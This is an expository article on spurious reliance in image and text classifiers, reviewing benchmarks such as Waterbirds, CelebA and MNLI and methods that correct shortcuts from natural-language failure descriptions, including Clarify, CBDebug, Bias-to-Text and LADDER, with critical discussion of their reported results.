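# Correcting Spurious Reliance from Natural-Language Descriptions of Model Failures

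## Spurious reliance and the tools for measuring it

An image classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds can score well without learning much about birds. Most photographs of waterbirds such as gulls have water in them, and most photographs of landbirds have trees or grass. A network that relies on the background will get most pictures right, but it will misclassify a gull on a lawn as a landbird. The association between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the data but may not hold where people use the model. Spurious reliance, or a shortcut, is the trained model's use of such a feature in its predictions. The methods that follow all start from a sentence that names the shortcut, such as "it looks at the water", and try to use it to correct the model.

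The problem extends beyond birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite networks that were meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but instead relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. They also note that in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, most pictures of tench, a fish, show a fisherman holding it.

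A model does not necessarily rely on a correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* using MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten surface cues with a solid statistical link to one of the answers. They then had a language model edit each cue out of real examples while keeping the relation between the sentences, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated answer fell. BERT, an older text model, and its successor RoBERTa had trained on the same data, but by this test BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. For three cues, removal moved BERT's predictions by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points but RoBERTa's by less than 3, and RoBERTa's confidence intervals included zero.

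The cue with the strongest correlation was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but the test did not detect reliance on it in either model. This result is less certain than the comparison between the models, because there may have been too few test cases. The cue appears in only 1% of contradictions, and the average drop was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for ordinary negation words, for which the test did detect reliance.

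### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Detecting a shortcut from a model's scores requires splitting the data into groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for each pair of a label and a value of the spurious feature. For example, if the labels are two kinds of bird and the spurious feature is one of two kinds of background, there are four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy among the groups.

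In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, half show waterbirds and half show landbirds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A model that classifies by background alone gets 475 of each right, for an average accuracy of 95%. But it misclassifies all 25 waterbirds on land and all 25 landbirds on water, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

Real networks fall between that model and a good one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on a dataset of this kind. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group, so it was using the bird to some extent.

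Worst-group accuracy is still an indirect measure of reliance, because a network can do badly on a group that is rare or hard without using a shortcut. An experiment that Kirichenko and colleagues ran for another purpose illustrates this. They trained one network on birds against plain grey backgrounds, so it could not learn from that training to associate water with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 75.2%, while a network trained on pictures with the 95% correlation scored 73.8%. The scores are nearly equal but must have different causes, so tests of reliance have to measure more than worst-group accuracy.

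### The recurring test sets

Four test sets come up again and again in this literature.

- **Waterbirds.** Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water or land scenes, with the 95% correlation described above. Of 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.
- **CelebA.** The task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
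- **CivilComments.** The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, has 450,000 online comments to classify as toxic or not. Classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention a demographic identity, so the benchmark takes the worst accuracy over 16 groups, one for each of eight identities with each label.
- **MNLI with HANS.** MNLI (also written MultiNLI) has at least two known shortcuts: negation words go with contradiction, and shared words go with implication. HANS is a separate test set for the shared-word shortcut.

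McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS from templates. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. They counted 2,158 cases in the MNLI training data that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. The four models they trained, including BERT, mostly scored below 10% on the HANS cases where the rule fails. The rule works on half of HANS, so a model that always answers "implies" gets 50% overall, which is the baseline for HANS results. In Ravuru and Srivastava's runs, BERT with ordinary training gets about 52%, and RoBERTa 74%.

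The Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each bird on each background, and Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups as in the training data when they compute average accuracy. Without that weighting, the average accuracy of the invented example's classifier, which uses only the background, would drop from 95% to 50%.

### Training when the groups are known

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

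$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The 56 waterbirds on land have about 1% of the weight in this average, so getting them wrong raises it only a little.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average over all examples with the average over the worst group. With $n_g$ examples in group $g$, the objective is

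$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weights of groups with high loss and scales each training update by the weight of the example's group.

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO does little by itself in a large network. Such a network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings both the average loss and the worst-group loss close to zero and leaves group DRO nothing to improve. On CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which stops the network from memorizing the training set, group DRO rose to 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

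They also tried a simpler remedy, sampling every group equally often. It worked nearly as well as group DRO on the two image sets (88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds, 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA). On MNLI it reached 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training and far below the 77.7% of group DRO. This failure is relevant to language-based corrections because many of them use some form of reweighting.

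Last-layer retraining takes less compute. A classification network has many layers that turn the input into a list of features, and a final layer that weighs those features to pick a label. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed training the whole network in the ordinary way, then keeping the features fixed and replacing the final layer with one fit by logistic regression on a small set in which all groups have equal size.

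They expected this to work because the network has already learned the bird features. They trained a network on Waterbirds data in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognize birds, but its final layer had given the background too much weight.

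The table gives their comparison, as worst-group accuracy in percent with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Test set | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 91.4 (93.5) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.9 (92.9) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MNLI (negation groups) | 65.9 (82.8) | 77.7 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 69.9 (88.9) | 70.1 (87.2) |

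Both corrections lower average accuracy somewhat, as one would expect if the background had helped the model classify typical pictures. The ERM baseline depends on the setup. It is 74.9% on Waterbirds here and 60.0% in the run by Sagawa and colleagues, so gains from different papers are hard to compare.

Last-layer retraining has not always been sufficient, despite the paper's title. It can only use information that the features still contain, and Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by using features from all layers. Results also depend on the task. Ravuru and Srivastava raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8% with last-layer retraining, but on MNLI the same procedure lowered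 BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not improve robustness. They suggest that a new final layer cannot reweight syntactic patterns that are spread across three classes.

### Connecting a phrase to images

All of this assumes that somebody knows which group each example belongs to. Most of the image methods use CLIP to find the pictures that match a phrase such as "water background". Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. Training on a batch of $N$ matching pairs raises their similarity and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ wrong pairings. The measure is cosine similarity, $\text{sim}(I,T) = \frac{e_I \cdot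 e_T}{\|e_I\|\,\|e_T\|}$, where $e_I$ and $e_T$ are the vectors of the image and the text. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP can classify a picture without further training if one writes a phrase for each class and takes the phrase most similar to the picture. One can also find the pictures with water in them by comparing every picture with "water background" and keeping those whose similarity is above a threshold.

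But CLIP also relies on shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models of this type. The number of parameters correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, but at only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the background and a second object both correlate with the type of car. So a larger CLIP model can't be relied on to fix the problem. For example, CLIP may well rate a duck on grass as more similar to "water background" than a sparrow on grass, because ducks and water appear together in so many captions. A rule based on that similarity would then put the duck in the wrong group.

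### Failure descriptions

A failure description is a phrase or sentence that names the feature or condition on which a model fails. Before the description can be used to correct the model, it needs grounding, a rule that determines which examples it applies to. The CLIP threshold is one such rule. For text, the rule can be a line of code that searches for certain words.

Descriptions can come from people or from models. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), a system that reweights training data according to what its users write, shows a user correct and incorrect predictions side by side and has them complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it". Ravuru and Srivastava instead gave a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asked for surface patterns, each with a matching line of code. For MNLI they got 625 candidates, and ten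 remained after they removed duplicates, repaired or dropped faulty code, and ran the statistical tests. Candidates are easy to generate but need this kind of filter. For example, Lee and colleagues cite an automatic method that offered "mammoth" as an explanation for a bird classifier's errors.

Descriptions also differ in how much they specify. "Ignore the background" says only what the model should stop using, while "look at the shape of the beak" says what it should use instead. Lee and colleagues restrict their users to the first kind, which they call negative knowledge. They argue that people can recognize a bird without being able to say how, and that a model that mostly works has only a few failures to list but a great many useful features. This argument seems right for object recognition, but it is weaker when the data has more than one shortcut. In UrbanCars, a model that has stopped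 using the background can still rely on the cow or the traffic light beside the car, and a description of the background problem does not prevent this.

Descriptions of failures also differ in scope. "Wrong on pictures with water" is true for landbirds but not for waterbirds, which the model gets wrong on land. Clarify shows users one class at a time, so it collects descriptions that apply to a single class, and each one splits that class in two. "The model relies on the background" applies to the whole task. Grounding it requires a rule that labels the background in images of every class, which produces a full set of groups.

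Any of these takes less work than older forms of supervision. Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, which for CelebA means 162,770 labels. Last-layer retraining needs group labels on a much smaller set, but someone still has to label each image in it. A sentence about a concept takes a few seconds to write and applies to the whole dataset, but the resulting group labels come from a rule that makes mistakes.

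Sagawa and colleagues gave an early indication of how much such mistakes reduce accuracy, before CLIP was used for this task. They repeated their CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of the gender label and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups in all. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the exact labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

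## Failures described by people and corrected by reweighting

The lipstick experiment suggests that approximate group labels can provide much of the benefit of exact ones, but it still needed a lipstick label on every training photograph. Clarify replaces those labels with a phrase that a user writes after looking at the model's mistakes. The Clarify study tests whether people with no training in machine learning can describe a shortcut well enough to correct it.

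### From a phrase to a new final layer

Lee and colleagues explain the interface with a toy classifier that is meant to distinguish squares from ovals but relies on color. The user views validation images (labeled images kept out of training) one class at a time. For the class "square", the left side shows blue squares that the model classified correctly, and the right side shows red squares that it mistook for ovals. The user therefore writes that the AI is often wrong on images that have "red" in them.

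CLIP then compares "red" with the validation images. The interface separates the images above a similarity threshold from the rest, and displays an error score for how well the phrase picks out the mistakes. For a threshold $\tau$, let $\text{Acc}_\tau$ be the average of two percentages: the mistakes that lie above the threshold, and the correct predictions that do not. The error score uses the best threshold:

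$$\text{error score} = 2\left(\max_{\tau}\text{Acc}_\tau - 0.5\right)$$

A phrase unrelated to the mistakes scores 0, and one that predicts them perfectly scores 1. If "red" matched 80% of the mistakes and 30% of the correct predictions, $\text{Acc}_\tau$ would be $(0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75$ and the error score would be 0.5.

A low score can mean that the user saw the right pattern but described it with a word that CLIP handles badly. The separated images show whether this happened, and if it did, "crimson" or "red square" may work better. If CLIP picked out the red squares correctly and the score is still low, color does not explain the mistakes, and the user has to look for something else, such as size or orientation.

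The final annotation has three parts: a class $c$, a text $T$ and a threshold $\tau$. The user can set the threshold by looking at a sample of images, or let the system take the one with the highest error score. The same rule then splits the training images of class $c$ in two:

$$D_{>} = \{(x_i, y_i) : y_i = c,\ \text{sim}(x_i, T) > \tau\}, \qquad D_{\le} = \{(x_i, y_i) : y_i = c,\ \text{sim}(x_i, T) \le \tau\}$$

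Clarify retrains the model to make the larger of the two average losses as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max\big(\mathcal{L}(f_\theta, D_{>}),\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta, D_{\le})\big)$$

This is group DRO with two groups derived from a phrase. As written, the formula covers only one class, so a model could satisfy it by always answering "square". Training must therefore include the other classes. Like last-layer retraining, Clarify refits only the final layer, which sits on top of a CLIP image network.

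### The user study

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 paid participants through Prolific. Participants needed some programming experience but no knowledge of machine learning. After a short tutorial, each person described the failures of a Waterbirds model and a CelebA model on each model's class with the highest error rate. This took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in parentheses. All results use the smaller of two CLIP networks. Lee and colleagues ran ERM, last-layer and group DRO themselves.

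| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.4 (96.0) | 31.1 (95.4) |
| ERM with equal weight for each class | 48.6 (95.2) | 65.8 (93.4) |
| Clarify, mean of 26 users | 69.8 (84.1) | 83.7 (93.2) |
| Clarify, best user | 82.5 (90.7) | 88.8 (92.9) |
| Clarify, one of the paper's authors | 75.7 (83.8) | 89.1 (92.1) |
| Last-layer retraining, true groups | 78.7 (90.8) | 90.6 (91.9) |
| Group DRO, true groups | 81.3 (88.1) | 89.2 (91.8) |

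The method worked much better on CelebA than on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a few minutes of a user's work brought worst-group accuracy to within 6 points of group DRO, which had the true label for every image, and average accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by a mean of 6.4 points across users, while average accuracy fell by 11.9. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by 17.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 7.9, so the phrases produced about a third of the gain with a larger loss in average accuracy. One likely reason is that each user described a single class. Upweighting hard examples in one class without balancing the other can make the model predict the first class too often.

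The CelebA gain is also less impressive than it looks, because blond people are a small part of the data. Giving the two classes equal weight, which requires no description, raises worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8%, two thirds of the average improvement users achieved. On Waterbirds, equal class weights lower worst-group accuracy, so they can't explain the gain over ERM there.

The phrases help less when the image network is better. With the larger CLIP network, ordinary training reaches 79.5% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, and a phrase written by one of the paper's authors raises this to 81.8%. Group DRO with true labels reaches 88.5%. Lee and colleagues compare their 81.8% with 45.2% for RoboShot, a method that edits embeddings without training, but nearly all of that difference comes from training a final layer rather than from the phrase.

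The summary figure for the study is hard to reconstruct. The paper's introduction gives an average increase of 17.1% in worst-group accuracy, but the gains over ERM in the table are 6.4 and 52.6 points, which average 29.5. An earlier workshop abstract, *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, gives 7.3%. The figures for each dataset are therefore a safer guide than any single average, though they too depend on the baseline. Lee and colleagues also list ERM results from an earlier paper, in which the worst Waterbirds group scores 7.9%.

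### What the users wrote

The users' scores may be too high because of how their phrases were selected. Most participants tried several phrases, and the means in the table use each user's phrase with the highest worst-group accuracy. Finding that phrase requires the true group labels, which Clarify is supposed to make unnecessary. In real use, the system would keep the phrase with the highest error score, as the paper's appendix describes, and the means would be the same or lower.

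Lee and colleagues print every phrase, so one can count how often people named the known shortcut. On Waterbirds, 20 of the 26 best phrases, counted generously, refer to some part of the background. Seven of these are "forest" or "forests", and others include "grass", "trees", "no water" and "sandy beaches". The remaining six include "seagulls", "beak" and "red". Two people wrote "water" where others wrote "forest", but a phrase for either side of the split can produce nearly the same groups because the loss treats the two subsets alike.

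On CelebA, where the known shortcut is gender, only seven of the 26 best phrases mention it, as in "men", "older women" or "short haired men". The other 19 include "pink", "smiles", "glasses", "curls" and "white backgrounds". Models trained with those 19 phrases still averaged at least about 82%, some 16 points above equal class weights. This follows from the overall mean of 83.7%, even if all seven people who named gender had matched the best user's score of 88.8%.

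Some of these phrases, such as "short hair", may work as substitutes for gender, but it is hard to see how the meaning of "pink" would correct a reliance on gender. The threshold is a more plausible explanation. If the system picks the threshold that best separates mistakes from correct predictions, any phrase slightly related to the mistakes will put more of them on one side. Most of the blond people the model misclassifies are probably men, so that side will contain extra men whatever the phrase. Upweighting that side then helps the worst-performing group. If this is right, the phrase works by selecting hard examples, and naming the shortcut is only one way to select them.

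The phrases with the highest error scores fit this account. "Men" or "males" appears about a dozen times among them, while plain "men" appears twice among the phrases with the best worst-group accuracy. So quite a few users found the true shortcut and saw it confirmed in the interface, but got a more robust model from another of their phrases. Chance probably played a part, since the highest of several noisy results often isn't the one with the best explanation.

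Lee and colleagues compare Clarify with other training methods, but these comparisons do not separate the effect of a phrase's content from the effect of splitting the class. To help separate them, one could take a phrase that nobody thinks describes the failure, set its threshold in the same way, and compare the resulting accuracy with that for "men". A simpler control would be to split the blond class at random into subsets of the same sizes. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) has a control of this kind for a different sort of feedback, in which a person looks at an image next to an edited version and decides whether to add the edited version to the training data. A "random teacher" makes the same decision at random, to check that the gain comes from the person's judgment and not from the additional images.

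Users also found failures that the benchmark does not measure. Several wrote "bleach blonds" or "darker blonde hair", and Lee and colleagues confirm that models consistently misclassify such people. They count this as a previously unknown spurious correlation, but dark blond hair is close to the boundary between the two classes and may simply be hard to classify. A description can be accurate about where a model fails without identifying a shortcut, and the interface cannot distinguish such descriptions from those that do identify one.

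Some participants in the Clarify study struggled to write useful phrases. Lee and colleagues report that some phrases were too generic or described the class itself, and that some users noticed only large, obvious objects. One participant said that finding the AI's weakness was the hard part. The difficulty does not seem specific to Clarify. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave 15 people sets of images that two algorithms had flagged as likely failures of an object detector, and asked them to hypothesize what was wrong. The algorithms helped somewhat compared with a naive baseline, but people still struggled to form a hypothesis from the images.

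### Unknown failures in ImageNet

Researchers already knew about the shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA. To look for new ones, Lee and colleagues used the interface themselves on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They dropped classes with accuracy below 20% or above 80%, because these have too few correct or wrong predictions to compare. For each remaining class, a captioning model and a keyword extractor proposed up to 50 keywords. They then went through the 100 classes whose keywords had the highest error scores and wrote the phrases themselves, with the top ten suggested keywords on the screen.

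They found describable failures in 31 classes. The phrase for "sliding door" was "car", because the model recognized sliding doors inside buildings but missed every one on a car. For "partridge" it was "tall grass", and for "terrapin", a kind of turtle, it was "pond". Other phrases look less like shortcuts, such as "tea cup", a kind of cup, for "cup" and "shaggy dog" for "briard", a long-haired dog breed.

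Each phrase divides its class into a majority split, where the model does well, and a minority split, where it does badly. Retraining with all 31 annotations used the same training images, weighted differently. It raised average accuracy on the minority splits from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

However, Lee and colleagues measured this gain on the same validation images they had used to find the phrases. The model had not trained on these images, but the choice of phrases depended on its mistakes on them. With only 50 validation images per class, a phrase can fit a handful of mistakes by chance. The original model had also misclassified nearly four in five of the images in the minority splits, so a retrained model that changed its predictions more or less at random would tend to get more of them right.

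On ImageNet-V2, a separate test set, the uncorrected model again did worse on the minority split in 25 of the 31 classes. This is good evidence that most of the failures are real. But this check did not include the corrected model, so the size of the improvement on new images is unknown.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a person was needed to describe the failure. They replaced their own phrase for each class with the top keyword from Bias-to-Text, which draws keywords from captions of misclassified images. Accuracy on the minority splits from these keywords was 45.2% before retraining and 44.3% after. The keywords were often poor descriptions of a failure. For "bighorn", a wild sheep, the top keyword was "goat", and for "spotlight" it was "street lamp", which matched a single image. The phrase Lee and colleagues had used was never the top keyword, and it was among the top ten in only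 5 of the 31 classes.

This shows that taking the first keyword without looking at it is a bad idea. It is weaker evidence that people generally do better than machines. The comparison covers only classes in which Lee and colleagues had already found a failure, and their phrases came with a threshold and an error score that favor splits with many mistakes. A minority split with 21.1% accuracy also leaves more to correct than one with 45.2%. Lee and colleagues could also see the machine-made keywords, so their result is better described as a person choosing among suggestions and improving on them. They recommend combining human and machine input.

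### Choosing concepts from a list

Some later work has given people this smaller task. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of spurious correlations in models that answer questions about images, annotators edited machine-proposed descriptions of the spurious feature. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), Enouen and Galhotra had people choose from a list and then reweighted the data. Their system, CBDebug, is therefore closely related to Clarify.

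CBDebug works on concept bottleneck models, which score an image for concepts such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak" and then predict the label from those scores alone. A user looks through the concepts and marks those that should not matter. The model's scores for the marked concepts then replace group labels, so CBDebug does not need a separate phrase and threshold.

To find the weights, CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels, so that the marked concepts no longer go with any class. It then trains a small classifier to estimate the probability $\eta(y_i, v_i)$ that a pair of label $y_i$ and concept scores $v_i$ comes from the shuffled copy. The weight of an image is

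$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}$$

CBDebug gives a low weight to an image of a waterbird on a beach, which is typical of the real data, and a high weight to one of a waterbird on grass. It also adds pictures of the marked concepts to low-weight images without changing their labels, for example by blending bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

Six people each marked concepts for two kinds of model on two datasets. With PIP-Net, whose concepts are patches of training images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 71.9% to 79.4%, and average accuracy rose slightly. With a model that uses CLIP to score written concepts, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 51.9%, but the standard deviation was 16.2 points, so the result depended heavily on the user and the training run.

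Enouen and Galhotra measured the intermediate steps. When they only deleted the marked concepts from the CLIP-based model, worst-group accuracy fell to 13.9%. When they also retrained the model in the ordinary way, accuracy rose to 33.2%, but the model then relied on substitutes for the deleted concepts. The five strongest concepts for landbirds had included "forest" and "tree", and after ordinary retraining they included "bamboo". After CBDebug, all five were features of birds.

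This is more direct evidence about reliance than worst-group accuracy because it shows what the prediction depends on, but it does not prove that the background has no influence. CLIP may score "duck-like body" higher when the picture contains water, and Enouen and Galhotra note that the remaining concepts can carry information from deleted ones. They also assume that a concept is spurious for the whole task, so users can express a problem like the sliding doors, where the feature "car" misleads the model in only one class, in Clarify but not in CBDebug.

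Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model mark the concepts instead of a person. On Waterbirds with the CLIP-based model, worst-group accuracy was 58.3% with the language model's choices and 51.9% with those of the six users. On MetaShift, it was 87.5% with the language model and 89.3% with the users. Both differences are small relative to the variation between runs, so the experiment shows no clear advantage for people in choosing from a short list of named concepts.

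## Group labels inferred from generated descriptions

The procedure can also run without a person. A program collects the images that a classifier gets wrong, captions them, extracts a phrase that recurs in the captions, labels every training image by that phrase, and retrains the classifier to improve on the group where it performs worst. Lee and colleagues tested the first half of such a system on ImageNet by comparing their Clarify phrases with the top keywords from Bias-to-Text, and the keywords did badly. Bias-to-Text does much better on Waterbirds and CelebA, where a single shortcut causes most of the errors.

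### Keywords from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues, in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2024), start from an ordinary classifier and a set of labeled validation images. For each class, a captioning model describes the images that the classifier got wrong, and a keyword extractor lists the words that recur. For misclassified waterbirds these include "forest" and "bamboo", but also "bird" and "species", which would turn up in captions of any bird. A score based on CLIP filters out such words:

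$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\text{sim}(a, D)$ is the average cosine similarity between the keyword $a$ and the images in $D$. On the paper's scale, which appears to multiply the differences by 100, "bamboo" scores 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "species" scores −0.09 and "bird" −0.17.

The keywords that score above 1.0 go into prompts such as "a photo of a bird in the forest", and CLIP assigns each training image to the prompt it resembles most. That assignment and the class label define the image's group, and group DRO trains the model using these groups. Bias-to-Text uses the model's mistakes to pick the keywords but not to match images to them, so an irrelevant word such as "pink" should be less likely to help than in Clarify.

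Kim and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.7% to 90.4% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true labels reached 89.9% and 90.0%. The two methods differ by less than the standard deviation between runs with true labels (1.3 and 1.5 points), so it is safer to treat their results as equal. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise in the true labels may explain their method's slightly higher accuracy.

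They also repeated the keyword search on classifiers trained with group DRO, which gives some evidence about reliance itself. The keyword "man" no longer appeared for blond hair, and the score of "water" for landbirds fell from 1.51 to 0.67. But the score of "forest" for waterbirds only fell from 2.27 to 1.97, so although the corrected classifier misclassified fewer waterbirds, those were still mostly in forests, and the background still mattered.

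The keyword with the highest score for misclassified landbirds is "seagull", at 3.10. Gulls are waterbirds, so the captioning model probably mistook landbirds on beaches for gulls. It seems to rely on the same shortcut as the classifier it is used to diagnose. This did little harm here because "seagull" still identifies pictures of the coast.

### Asking about the background instead of the bird

In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) argue that CLIP's own reliance on backgrounds makes it useful for correcting another model. They prompted pretrained models, without further training, for either the label of each example or the value of its spurious feature. They used CLIP for images and Llama-2, a language model, for text. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

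| What the prompt asks for | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 59.4 | 77.7 | 59.3 | 76.5 |
| Label, with an instruction to ignore the spurious feature | 61.4 | 86.7 | 52.8 | 78.0 |
| Label and spurious feature together | 57.4 | 78.5 | 54.3 | 75.7 |
| Spurious feature | 90.6 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 92.4 |

Setlur and colleagues conclude that describing the spurious feature in the classification prompt does not help. This is right on average, but the effect varied by dataset. The instruction to ignore the feature improved results on CelebA by 9 points and worsened them on CivilComments by 6. Kim and colleagues got a more consistent gain by adding their keywords to CLIP's class prompts and averaging over them, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.3% to 61.7%. When they added keywords with negative scores as a control, accuracy fell to 45.4%,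 so the content of the description mattered. The gain was still small compared with the gain from retraining.

Setlur and colleagues' explanation starts with the captions CLIP was trained on. If waterbirds nearly always appear with water, "waterbird" and "water" go with almost the same pictures, and training gives both phrases almost the same vector. The image network then gives more weight to the less noisy feature, which is water, because it looks much the same from one picture to the next while birds vary in shape and pose. A gull on a lawn therefore gets a vector close to "land", which is correct for the background but wrong for the bird.

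They prove this for a simplified model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the spurious feature $c$ equals $y$ with probability $p$. An image contains $c$ exactly, but contains the label only as a noisy value with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$. With unlimited training data and large enough $\sigma_r$, the errors in the worst group are

$$\text{err}_{\text{label}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{erfc}(-c_1 p\,\sigma_r), \qquad \text{err}_{\text{spurious}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{erfc}(c_2 p\,\sigma_r)$$

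where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The function erfc is above 1 for negative arguments and falls towards 0 for large positive ones, so the first error is above one half and the second is small. Real models do not go that far. On the three test sets with two classes, the worst groups in the table are all above 50%.

Prompting for Robustness corrects spurious reliance by having the pretrained model label the spurious feature in every training example and then running group DRO on a final layer. A person supplies the description of the feature, but a keyword from Bias-to-Text could be used instead. For MNLI, a pretrained model is not really necessary, because a line of code like those in UNMASK would find the negation words without error.

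The wording of the prompt strongly affects the labels. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also used a large CLIP model to label the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but its labels were correct for only 72.0% of the worst group, compared with 90.6% for Setlur and colleagues. Inferring the background from a trained classifier's mistakes (16.1%) or from clusters of similar images (17.9%) was still far less accurate on this group. Jiang and colleagues then kept CLIP fixed and trained only the vectors of its text prompt, giving more weight to small groups and groups with low accuracy.

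In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues turn the description into images. An image generator generates 50 images of a concept such as "land background" and 50 of its opposite. A linear classifier trained to separate the two sets in the feature space of the model being corrected gives a direction in that space. Training images far along this direction go into the "land" group. The method, Concept DRO, uses these inferred groups both to train the final model and to choose it, so it needs no true group labels for either step.

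On Waterbirds, prompts that named the actual backgrounds (bamboo, broadleaf trees, the ocean and lakes) led to 88.8% accuracy in the worst group. The vaguer prompt "a photo of a land background" and its counterpart for water led to 53.1%, below the 62.6% of ordinary training. So groups inferred from a description can make the model worse even when the description identifies the right shortcut. On CelebA, a vague prompt lowered accuracy by less, from 87.9% to 75.6%.

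### From sentences to hypotheses

Some shortcuts can't be expressed as keywords. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic dataset in which one class always has a yellow box to the left of a red one. The words "yellow", "red" and "box" describe both classes, and only the arrangement of the boxes differs.

LADDER therefore works with whole sentences. It maps the classifier's own features into CLIP's space and, for each class, subtracts the average vector of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. It then retrieves the captions closest to this difference (200 for ordinary photographs), such as "a duck swimming in the ocean" for waterbirds. GPT-4o, a language model, receives the captions but no images and proposes hypotheses about what the classifier depends on, each with several test sentences. If a hypothesis is right, the classifier should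 make more errors on images that do not resemble its test sentences, and LADDER checks whether this happens. The cases it identified correctly include the boxes.

For each hypothesis that passes, LADDER labels every image in a held-out set for the attribute, balances the set and refits the final layer. This produces one final layer per hypothesis, and LADDER classifies a new image with the layer whose hypothesis fits it best. Using a separate layer for each hypothesis avoids a problem that Sarridis and colleagues describe in datasets with several spurious features. The number of groups is the number of classes multiplied by the number of values of each feature, so two classes with two binary features already make eight groups, and the rarest may contain very few images.

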